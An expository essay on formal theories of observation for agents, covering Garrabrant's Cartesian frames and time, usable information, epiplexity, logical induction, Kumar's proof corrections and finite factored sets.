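An agent that watches the program run will find out if it halts, but will never find out by watching that it runs forever. In the 1980s, the computer scientists Michael Smyth, Samson Abramsky and Steven Vickers developed theories of observation with this asymmetry. In such a theory, an event counts as observable if a finite amount of observation confirms it whenever it is true, even though the agent might wait forever without learning that it is false.

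An agent can confirm "S and T" by waiting until it has confirmed both, and "S or T" by watching for both and stopping when it confirms either. The second method also works for an infinite "or". Observable events are not closed under "not", because confirming that a program never halts would take forever. Confirming an infinite "and" can also take forever. Mathematicians call a collection of sets with these closure properties a topology.

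For example, suppose an agent measures a temperature again and again, with an error that shrinks towards zero:

| Event | Can the agent always confirm it when true? | Can the agent always refute it when false? |
|---|---|---|
| above 0° | yes | no, because the temperature may be exactly 0° |
| at least 0° | no, because the temperature may be exactly 0° | yes |
| exactly 0° | no | yes |

These theories don't include every consequence either. "At least 0°" follows from "above 0°", but only "above 0°" is observable in this sense. An agent that confirms that the temperature is above 0° also confirms that it is at least 0°. But if the temperature is exactly 0°, the agent can never confirm that it is at least 0°, even though this is true.

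One-sided observation allows half of the policies that Garrabrant requires. An agent can follow "ring a bell if the program halts, otherwise do nothing" by running the program and ringing the bell if it stops, as long as the worlds don't record when the bell rings. It can't follow "do nothing if the program halts, otherwise ring the bell", because it would never know when to ring.

The philosopher Kevin Kelly applies the same structure to scientific inquiry. A single white raven confirms that some raven isn't black, but no number of black ravens refutes it. Kelly also studies methods that eventually settle on the right answer without any signal that they have. In the halting problem, where the question is whether a program ever stops, one can start with the guess "runs forever" and switch to "halts" if the program stops. This method changes its answer at most once and is wrong for only a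 finite time, but as long as the answer is "runs forever", it might still change.

### Infinitely many possibilities

Closure under infinite combinations can also fail when nothing is hard to compute. Suppose the environment picks a natural number and the agent outputs 0 or 1. Each of the agent's policies specifies outputs for finitely many numbers and one default output for all the others, so every policy is constant from some number on. This example isn't Garrabrant's, but his definition applies to it.

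The agent observes whether the number is 7, because it can follow one policy for 7 and another for the rest by changing one entry in the second policy's list. The same is true of any other number. But it can't observe whether the number is even, because the policy "1 for even numbers, 0 for odd numbers" never becomes constant. The observable events about the number are the finite sets and those that leave out only finitely many numbers. So the agent can observe "it is 0", "it is 2", "it is 4" and so on, but not their infinite "or", "the number is even". For the same reason, it can't observe whether the number is prime.

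When W is finite, a single partition describes all the observables, but here it doesn't. If we again define a world's cell as the intersection of all observable events that contain it, each cell contains all the worlds with one particular number. An agent with every function from numbers to outputs has the same cells but, unlike this agent, observes whether the number is even.

Economists have disagreed about a related problem, which concerns whether to represent information by a partition or by a sigma-algebra, a collection of events closed under "not" and under "or" for any list of events, even an infinite one. Suppose one person learns the exact value of a number between 0 and 1, and another learns only whether it is below one half. The first person's partition puts each number in its own cell. The smallest sigma-algebra containing these cells consists of the countable sets, whose members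 can be listed, and the sets that leave out only countably many numbers. The event "below one half" is neither kind of set, so if people can act only on events in their sigma-algebra, the first person can't act on whether the number is below one half and may prefer the second person's information. Juan Dubra and Federico Echenique used a paradox of this kind in 2004 to argue that sigma-algebras are a poor model of information.

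Carlos Hervés-Beloso and Paulo Monteiro defended the use of sigma-algebras in 2013. The paradox arises with the smallest sigma-algebra that contains the cells, and disappears with one that also contains larger unions of cells, such as "below one half". In a Cartesian frame, the agent's options determine which events to include. The partition alone determines what the agent's evidence settles, but when there are infinitely many cells, it may not determine what the agent can act on.

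### Usable information

The definition of Obs(C) gives the lamp circuit no credit for the 14 policies it has. A measure of how well an agent can predict something does give partial credit. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define such a measure for an agent that can use only a certain family V of predictive models. Let f[x](y) be the probability that model f gives to the answer y after seeing x, and let f[∅](y) be the probability it gives to y without seeing anything. The usable information that X provides about Y is

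I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average of −log f[x](y) that models in V can achieve, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest average without the input. With logarithms to base 2, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 1/2 pays a penalty of 1 bit, and a model that is certain of the right answer pays nothing. The agent must always have the option of ignoring the input, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every model, usable information is the same as Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another.

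Suppose, for example, that each of the two switches is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the other. Each model in V takes a starting value, adds points for each switch that is up, and converts the total into a probability that rises smoothly with the total.

| Question | Shannon information in the switches | Usable information |
|---|---|---|
| Are both switches up? | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
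| Is at least one switch up? | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Is exactly one switch up? | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The switch positions determine the answers to all three questions, but for the last one the best model in V gives a probability of 1/2 whatever the positions are. If a separate device computes whether exactly one switch is up and sends the answer to the agent on a single wire, the usable information rises from 0 bits to 1 bit.

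According to the data-processing inequality, the result of a calculation on X can't provide more Shannon information about Y than X does. Xu and colleagues conclude that computation can create usable information, as when someone decrypts an intercepted message. *Data Checklist* (2024) instead says that processing creates no new information but makes existing information more usable, so the inequality still holds. The two descriptions are compatible because the inequality is about Shannon information, which stays at 1 bit in the example.

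Some restrictions on an agent's policies leave no room for such a gain. *Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026) restricts the overall relation between the facts and the agent's actions, not how the agent arrives at them. If we forbade any policy that lights the lamp exactly when one switch is up, a separate device wouldn't help, because the overall policy would still be forbidden. Under restrictions of this kind, processing the data or adding noise to it can never improve the agent's best achievable result.

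Such a restriction can still make an informative signal useless. Van Rooyen's example is a fairness rule, which a loan decision can illustrate. Suppose a lender sees a reading of "good" or "bad" for each applicant but not which of two groups the applicant belongs to. The reading is always right for the first group and 80% of the time for the second. The rule requires that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups, and likewise for people who wouldn't. If the lender grants a loan with probability p after a good reading and q after a bad one, people who would repay have a chance of p in the first group and 0.8p + 0.2q in the second. These are equal only if p = q, so the lender has to ignore the reading. Van Rooyen leaves limits on computation to future work.

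Usable information is an average, so an input can be useful overall and harmful in a particular case. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a single-case version of the measure, which can be negative. Suppose rain and dry weather are equally likely, and a sensor is right 90% of the time. When the sensor is right, it raises the probability of the true weather from 50% to 90%, a gain of 0.85 bits. When it is wrong, it lowers that probability to 10%, a loss of 2.32 bits. The average gain is 0.53 bits.

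### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, object that usable information limits how long a model may take to make a prediction, but not how long it takes to find the model. The best model in the family might require unlimited training. They put a single time limit T on both. Among all programs P that assign probabilities to the data X within this limit, they choose the one that minimises

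|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. For the best program, the first term is the *epiplexity* of the data, which measures the structure that an observer with this much time can learn. The second term is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what still looks random to that observer.

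A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed of k bits into a longer string of n bits. The seed determines the whole string, so the string contains only k bits of Shannon information. If secure generators exist, as cryptographers believe, no observer limited to polynomial time can distinguish the string from a random one except by a negligible margin. Finzi and colleagues prove that the string's time-bounded entropy, which measures how random it appears to such observers, is close to n bits. They also prove that its epiplexity, which measures how much structure these observers can learn from it, is close to constant, so the generator's fixed calculation adds hardly any such structure.

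They also trained language models on cellular automata. These are rows of cells, each on or off, in which a cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. The models saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 steps. The first row and the rule determine the last row completely, but the results depended on the rule:

| Rule | What happened in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
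|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | the model quickly learned to predict the result | low | low |
| 30 | the model made no progress | high | low |
| 54 | the model kept improving slowly | medium | high |

More computing power doesn't always increase epiplexity. In another experiment with rule 54, models that predicted the final row directly learned increasingly complicated patterns as their computing budget grew. Above a certain budget, a model that worked through the intermediate rows did better, and the estimated epiplexity fell sharply, because a model with enough time can apply the simple rule repeatedly, and that rule has a shorter description than a collection of shortcuts.

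Deriving one fact from another can also take more computation in one direction than in the other. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games in two formats, one giving the moves and then the final position, and the other giving them in the reverse order. Working out the position from the moves is straightforward, but recovering the moves from the position is harder. With more compute, the second format had both higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. Models trained on it were also better at a new task, judging which side had the advantage.

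Because nobody can search through all programs, Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler method uses the area between the training loss curve and the final loss, and they admit that it isn't rigorous. Their more rigorous method is typically two to ten times slower. According to *Compositional Objectives* (2026), neither method naturally gives a low-compute signal for training a network directly. Epiplexity measures how much learnable structure there is, not whether it is relevant to a particular task. The time-bounded entropy of one fact given another measures how well an observer can predict the first from the second.

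### Prices for unproved statements

An agent may also need to act before it has finished a calculation. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) distinguish two kinds of uncertainty about a computer's output. Someone may not know the input, or may know the algorithm and the input but not have worked out the result. As an example of the second kind, few people know whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, though finding out requires no further observation of the world.

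Standard probability theory does not allow the second kind, because a consequence is at least as probable as whatever implies it. If the digit is a 7, this fact follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. A perfect reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

Garrabrant and colleagues instead treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents corresponds to a probability of 50%. A separate process slowly proves theorems, and the reasoner updates its prices every day. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if, roughly, no trading strategy that a computer can generate in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

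Suppose T follows from S, but a share in S costs 60 cents and a share in T costs 50. A trader can sell a share in S, buy one in T and keep the 10 cents. She can't lose, because T is true whenever S is. If the reasoner kept making mistakes that followed a simple pattern, a trader could exploit it forever, so a logical inductor has to correct such mistakes eventually, though it may make any finite number of them first. In the limit, its probability for T is at least as high as for S whenever T follows from S.

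A logical inductor also learns patterns in statements that it can't yet check. If it kept pricing shares in "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents for ever larger n, a trader could sell one each time and gain 40 cents per share on average, because only about one share in ten would pay $1. So the price approaches 10 cents if the late digits are hard to predict. If a program can't output both 0 and 1, a logical inductor also learns to give the two outputs probabilities that add up to no more than 100%, even before it can run the program.

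A market that paid out only when someone proved a statement would be one-sided in the same way as watching for a program to halt. If neither a statement nor its opposite had a proof, a share in either one would never pay. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains how logical induction avoids this. Logical induction values the traders' shares in every assignment of true and false that is consistent, under the rules for "and", "or" and "not", with what has been proved so far. Each of these assignments makes either the statement or its opposite true, so a statement without a proof can have a probability above zero, and the probabilities of the statement and its opposite still add up to 1.

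*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the original paper, stresses that logical inductors outpace the process that proves the theorems. But the original paper calls the algorithm impractical. It uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't choose which questions to work on. Its good properties hold only in the long run, with poor guarantees about how long that is.

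Nobody has yet combined these prices with Cartesian frames satisfactorily, and Garrabrant lists doing so as a major open problem. If all of a frame's worlds respect arithmetic, "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" is either the empty event or W, so every agent observes whether it is true without calculating anything. To represent an agent that hasn't worked out the digit, the modeller would have to add worlds in which the digit is different, like the impossible worlds that Hintikka proposed for knowledge.

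## When an observation is made and when its consequences are worked out

One could say that an agent observes a fact before it observes the consequences, because calculation takes time. A Cartesian frame has no time steps to represent that order, and a single row can stand for something as long as pushing a button every day for five years. *Time in Cartesian Frames* (2020), the last post in Garrabrant's series, shows how to divide such a frame into stages and work out what the agent can observe from each stage on.

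### One digit, two decisions

In Garrabrant's example, Yosef and Zoe write a three-digit binary number. Yosef picks the first digit, Zoe picks the second, and Yosef picks the third. Each of them sees the digits already written. The possible worlds are the eight numbers from 000 to 111. Yosef has eight options, because he picks a first digit and one of four ways to choose the third:

| Yosef's first digit, then third digit | Zoe writes 0 | Zoe writes 1 | Zoe copies the first digit | Zoe writes the opposite |
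|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then 0 | 000 | 010 | 000 | 010 |
| 0, then 1 | 001 | 011 | 001 | 011 |
| 0, then copy the second | 000 | 011 | 000 | 011 |
| 0, then the opposite of the second | 001 | 010 | 001 | 010 |
| 1, then 0 | 100 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| 1, then 1 | 101 | 111 | 111 | 101 |
| 1, then copy the second | 100 | 111 | 111 | 100 |
| 1, then the opposite of the second | 101 | 110 | 110 | 101 |

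Yosef can't observe the second digit in this frame. If Zoe copies the first digit, the second digit depends on what Yosef wrote, so her column is mixed. Yosef couldn't observe the second digit even if Zoe had only her first two options. He would need a policy that gives 000 if she writes 0 and 110 if she writes 1, but he has to write the first digit before she writes hers.

But Yosef can clearly respond to the second digit when he picks the third. Garrabrant represents this by handing the first decision to the environment, which he calls externalizing. The construction has four steps:

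1. Choose a partition T of the worlds to represent a time. Two worlds share a cell if their histories agree up to that time.
2. Put two of the agent's options in the same group if, for each option of the environment, both lead to the same cell of T.
3. Let the environment pick the group, as well as its own option.
4. Let the agent pick a plan that names one option from every group.

An event or a partition is observable after time T if it is observable in the frame that results.

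If T is the time just after the first digit, Yosef's options form two groups of four, one for each first digit, so he has 4 × 4 = 16 plans. The environment has 2 × 4 = 8 columns. Merging duplicates leaves four, one for each way to write the first two digits. Yosef's plans are all the functions from the first two digits to the third, so he observes the second digit.

Yosef gains options when the environment picks the first digit instead of him, because his plan then has to cover both cases. In the original frame, once he writes 0 as the first digit, it makes no difference what he would have done after writing 1.

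The same construction works for the later times:

| Digits already settled | Yosef's options | Observable events | Does he control the first digit? | Does he control the third digit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 2 | yes | yes |
| the first | 16 | 16 | no | yes |
| the first two | 16 | 16 | no | yes |
| all three | 1 | 256 | no | no |

The second and third rows are the same because Yosef never controlled the second digit. He observes it "after the first digit", even though Zoe hasn't written it yet. Garrabrant explains that each frame represents the agent from that time onward, not at a single moment. At the end, Yosef observes everything and controls nothing, like the powerless bystander.

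Garrabrant proves that, as time passes, an agent can gain observables but not lose them, and can lose controllables but not gain them. He describes time as "a sort of ritual" in which an agent gives up control in exchange for the ability to condition on the world.

To see why observables are never lost, suppose that S is observable in the original frame, and take any two plans q0 and q1. For each group b, let q2(b) be an option in if(S, q0(b), q1(b)). In every column, q2(b) has the same result as q0(b) or q1(b), and those two options lead to the same cell of T. So q2(b) leads there too and belongs to group b. Therefore q2 is a plan, and it is the conditional policy we need.

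For control, suppose some plan guarantees S after time T. Each option named in the plan then guarantees S by itself, so the agent could already guarantee S in the original frame. The same argument applies to the opposite of S.

A fact that is settled by time T may still be unobservable after T. In the umbrella frame C₁, where the agent can't see the weather, in each column both options lead to the same weather, so they form a single group. Assigning the weather to the environment therefore changes nothing, and the agent still can't observe whether it rains.

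Garrabrant also suggests looking jointly at what a part of the agent could choose and what that part observes. Yosef can choose both of his digits while observing nothing, or choose the third while observing the first two. Each level of detail in the choice limits how detailed the observation can be. Garrabrant thinks the frontier formed by these limits looks a lot like time.

### Two descriptions of the same observation

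Garrabrant gives eight equivalent definitions of observing a finite partition. Two of them differ in how they treat the outcomes that didn't happen.

In the first account, which Garrabrant calls updateful, the agent splits into versions that each assume a different outcome. The agent observes the weather if choosing separately for each version gives back the original frame. The umbrella frame C₂ meets this condition because he built it this way from a rain frame and a sun frame.

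In the second, which he calls updateless, the agent is a team, and each member has power in only one outcome. The member in charge of rain has this frame:

| The rain member | Rain | Sun, and the other member takes the umbrella | Sun, and the other member leaves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| take the umbrella | ur | us | ns |
| leave it | nr | us | ns |

The rain member's choice makes no difference when the sun shines, which is different from assuming that it is raining. The sun member has the corresponding frame, and together they have 2 × 2 = 4 joint policies, which are the four rows of C₂.

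Garrabrant prefers the team definition, although it is more complicated, because it handles approximate observation better. Suppose the camera is sometimes wrong, and one member of the team acts whenever the reading is "rain". A version of the agent that assumed rain would sometimes assume something false, whereas the team member would only have some influence on sunny days when the camera is wrong.

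An agent is powerless outside an event S if, whenever one of its options leads outside S, all of its options lead to the same world. Garrabrant notes that such an agent is also powerless outside any event that follows from S. In the frame D, where the gauge can't distinguish snow from sun, the rain member is powerless outside rain, so it is also powerless outside precipitation.

But observing *whether* there is precipitation also requires a member that is powerless outside sunny weather. The gauge agent's other member makes one decision covering both snow and sun, so it isn't powerless in snow. The consequence therefore holds for one member of the team, but the whole agent doesn't gain a new observable.

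A third definition first gives the agent control of the event and then returns that control to the environment. If we let the agent of C₁ choose the weather as well as the umbrella, it has four options and the environment has only one. If we then return control of the weather to the environment, the agent needs a plan for each kind of weather, and the result is C₂. Applying the same two steps to C₂ gives C₂ again. An agent with at least one option observes an event exactly when this procedure leaves its frame unchanged, apart from duplicate rows and columns.

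Garrabrant compares this with a weaker condition, under which the agent only has to observe the event after handing it over. He thinks the weaker condition might fit philosophical intuition better. Yosef meets this condition for the first digit because he can respond to that digit after writing it, although he can't observe it in the original frame.

### Corrections to the proofs

Ramana Kumar formally checked Garrabrant's proofs and found several errors, one of which concerned agents with no options. If neither the agent nor the environment has any options, the agent observes every event under the original definition, because there is no pair of options to test. Kumar proved that this agent fails one version of the team definition for some partitions when W is finite and has more than one world. He confirmed that the definitions agree if they make an exception for agents with no options.

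Garrabrant also had to require that W contain at least one world. Otherwise, the definition in terms of conditional policies could require an option when there were none, while the original definition would be satisfied automatically.

Kumar found another error in a step that treated two frames with different numbers of options as the same. In C₂, choosing one of the four rows for rain and one for sun gives 4 × 4 = 16 pairs, but the frame has only four rows. The frames are equivalent only after we merge duplicates. With help from Rohin Shah, Kumar proved the version the argument needed and repaired a further step by merging duplicates at the start.

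In *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, Garrabrant claimed that if an agent can choose which of two agents to be, it controls only what at least one of them controls. Kumar gave a counterexample with two small frames, but the umbrella story provides a simpler one. Suppose one agent can only take the umbrella and another can only leave it at home. Neither controls whether it has an umbrella, but an agent that can choose which of them to be does.

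### Inference as a later observation

An agent can come to observe an event because time passes or because the modeller leaves out some detail. Garrabrant thought these two effects might be the same, in which case a modeller could treat working out a consequence as a later observation. Kumar argued against this, using the example of the machine that has to say whether a number is prime.

The machine can't observe primality if the worlds record heat, but it can if they don't. Ignoring heat has the same effect as replacing every cold world with the corresponding hot one. Kumar asked whether handing some of the machine's choices to the environment could produce the same frame.

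Handing over a choice can't produce the matrix without cold worlds, because it never changes which worlds appear in the matrix. Every entry in the new matrix comes from the old one, and every old entry still appears somewhere. The original matrix contains eight worlds, four hot and four cold, while the matrix without cold worlds contains only the four hot ones.

Kumar's argument shows that the two operations produce different frames, but the machine could still observe something new after handing over a choice. Garrabrant's definitions settle what happens if it hands over the decision whether to heat up. The four hot options form one group and the two cold options form another, so the machine has 4 × 2 = 8 plans:

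| Event | Observable after the machine has decided whether to heat up? |
|---|---|
| the machine is cold | yes |
| the machine is hot and the number is prime | yes |
| the machine is hot and the number isn't prime | yes |
| the number is prime | no |

If the environment picks "hot", the machine has all four ways of answering, so its answer can depend on whether the number is prime. If it picks "cold", the machine has only its two fixed answers. The machine therefore observes whether the number is prime only in the worlds where it has heated up. This is a reasonable model of inference as a later observation, since the machine gets the result only after it has committed the resources.

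Handing over choices still doesn't let the machine observe the exact number first and its primality later, because the result is always another Cartesian frame, to which the closure theorem also applies. A modeller who wants primality to become observable later has to make at least one exact number unobservable until then.

### A proof of one's own action

Sometimes an agent's inference is about the agent itself. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take one box containing an unknown amount of money, or take that box and another with $1,000. A predictor has already put a lot of money in the first box if it expected the agent to take only that one, and almost none if it expected the agent to take both.

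In a variant called "agent simulates predictor", the agent can work out the prediction before it chooses. It might reason that the contents of the first box are already fixed, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. But a predictor that foresees this reasoning leaves the first box almost empty.

Garrabrant discusses a version in which the agent receives a proof that it will take a certain action, and then chooses. By choosing, the agent also determines which proof it receives. Suppose that the proof is always correct and nothing else varies:

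| Option | Result |
|---|---|
| take one box | the proof says "one box", and the agent takes one |
| take both boxes | the proof says "both boxes", and the agent takes both |

The agent can't observe the proof's conclusion, because the only column is mixed with respect to it. The missing policy is "take both boxes if the conclusion is 'one box', and one box if it is 'both boxes'", which would make every proof false. The agent may read every line of the proof, but it can't make its choice depend freely on the conclusion, as it could with a weather report.

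Garrabrant wants to say that the full proof isn't a "true input" for the agent. The proof has to compress the agent's deliberation, or the agent couldn't understand it. He also wants to say that deciding what to do on seeing a proof comes before the proof in "logical time", even if it happens later in clock time. He hopes Cartesian frames are a step towards a notion of input as a matter of degree.

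In an interview with Filan (2021) on the ninth episode of the podcast AXRP, Garrabrant says that there need not be a loop if a predictor is always right and the agent can't see the prediction. The agent's choice is a single fact that determines both how the predictor fills the boxes and which boxes the agent takes. A loop arises if the agent can also simulate the predictor, because the agent can then see what it is predicted to do and do the opposite.

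He proposes to resolve this by distinguishing a fact about a computation from the whole computation. A program trace is a complete record of the steps a program takes. An agent's computation can include a prediction or a proof of what the agent will do, but the full trace can't fit inside itself. The proof is a less detailed version of the trace, and it can come earlier.

Garrabrant applies the same idea to two programs that read each other's code and each cooperate if it can prove the other will. He would say that an abstract proof of cooperation comes first and the detailed runs of both programs come later, although each program's cooperation seems to cause the other's.

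### Why a fixed set of worlds fits badly

Treating a logical fact as an input is difficult even if the fact isn't about the agent. Suppose a program reads a weather sensor that shows "rain". We can ask what the program would have done if the sensor had shown "dry", because a dry day was possible. If the program's input is a theorem instead, we can still give it the theorem's negation and see what it does, but there is no consistent world in which the theorem is false.

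The modeller has to add impossible worlds to represent an agent that hasn't worked out a digit of π, and these worlds fit badly with Garrabrant's account of time.

He distinguishes two views of what happens to possible worlds as time passes. On the updateful view, the agent eliminates worlds. On the updateless view, which he prefers, the agent keeps all the worlds and becomes able to tell them apart. After a coin lands heads, the agent can still consider what it would have done if it had landed tails. A policy covers both outcomes, and both were possible when the agent chose it.

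Suppose the modeller instead includes ten worlds, one for each value that a distant digit of π might have. When the agent finishes the calculation, it learns that nine of these worlds were never possible. A fixed set W can't represent this discovery, because the nine worlds remain possible in the model if W includes them, even after the agent has ruled them out, and the agent has nothing to discover if W omits them. For this reason, Garrabrant worries that frames, which assume a set of possible but unrealised worlds, won't work well with uncertainty about logic.

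A commenter on *Against Time in Agent Models* suggests replacing complete worlds with partial observations. One partial observation is later than another if every proposition true at the earlier one is also true at the later one. Before an agent calculates the digit, neither "it is a 7" nor "it isn't a 7" is true at its partial observation, so no impossible world is needed.

This suggestion resembles the theories in which an agent can confirm that a program halts but may never confirm that it doesn't. It describes a gradual calculation more naturally than a fixed set of worlds does. But it has the same drawback for conditional policies, since an agent that hasn't confirmed S may not know whether S is false or just unproved. The suggestion doesn't include a rule for how such an agent should choose.

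### Finite factored sets

In his next framework, finite factored sets, Garrabrant tries to derive time from how a set of possibilities breaks up into independent questions. He tells Filan in the interview that he was dissatisfied with Cartesian frames because they take as given both the division into agent and environment and the function that produces a world from each pair of options.

A factorization of a finite set is a collection of partitions, called factors, each with at least two cells. Choosing one cell from each factor must always pick out exactly one member of the set. For example, the set of 32 strings of five binary digits can be factored into five questions, one about the value of each digit. Any list of answers fits exactly one string.

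The history of a partition is the smallest set of factors that determines which of its cells we are in. For "do the first two digits match?", the history consists of those two digits. One partition comes no later than another if its history is contained in the other's. Two partitions are orthogonal if their histories have no factors in common.

If the answer to one question settles the answer to another, the first question's history contains the second's. A consequence in this sense is therefore never later than what it follows from. For example, we can factor the numbers 10, 11, 12 and 13 with two questions, "is it odd?" and "is it greater than 11?". In this range, the odd numbers are exactly the primes, so the history of primality contains only the first question. The history of the exact number contains both. Primality is therefore earlier than the exact number, although a person would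 normally read the number first.

The result depends on the factorization. If the questions are "is it greater than 11?" and "is it 11 or 12?", we need both answers to find out whether the number is prime. Primality and the exact number then have the same history, so neither comes first.

This order is therefore not the order in which an agent works things out. Garrabrant wants it for cases where an agent chooses an action by using a model of the action's consequences, so the consequences seem to come both before and after the choice. If the model is a less detailed version of the consequences, it can come before the choice, while the full consequences come after it. Judea Pearl's causal diagrams, Garrabrant's starting point, have trouble here because their best methods don't work well when one variable is a function of another.

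Garrabrant also defines observation in this framework. An agent observes an event E, relative to the features of the world it cares about, if two conditions hold:

- The agent's choice is orthogonal to whether E happens.
- If E doesn't happen, the agent's choice is orthogonal to everything it cares about.

An agent that meets both conditions can safely assume that E happens, because if E doesn't happen, the agent's choice makes no difference to anything it cares about.

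These conditions exclude some cases in which an agent sees something. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the agent sees the money but doesn't observe it in this sense, because its choice affects whether the money is there, which violates the first condition.

Another case, "counterfactual mugging", violates the second. A predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for money. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. An agent that sees tails doesn't observe tails in Garrabrant's sense, because its decision whether to pay also affects what it gets if the coin lands heads.

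Unlike Obs(C), this notion extends to weaker events, as long as the agent's choice doesn't affect whether they happen. This follows from Garrabrant's definition, because fewer possibilities lie outside a weaker event, and the agent's choice makes no difference in any of them. If an agent can safely assume rain, it can also safely assume precipitation. To observe a whole partition, such as whether there is precipitation, the agent must again divide into parts that each observe a different cell, so the agent with the gauge still can't observe whether there is precipitation.

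Finite factored sets don't yet solve the problem of logical uncertainty. Garrabrant had hoped to use the probabilities that logical induction assigns to logical facts to work out which facts come before others. One obstacle appears even with two fair coins. The result of the first coin is independent of the result of the second, and also of whether the coins match, but the second result and whether the coins match together determine the first.

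Orthogonality doesn't allow this pattern, because a partition that is orthogonal to each of two others is also orthogonal to the two combined. Garrabrant expects logical induction to produce probabilities like those of the coins many times, at least approximately. He describes finite factored sets as much closer to handling logical causality than Pearl's diagrams, but "still far from ready". He also tells Filan that he is reluctant to build on logical induction, because it takes time as given and he doesn't yet know what time is.
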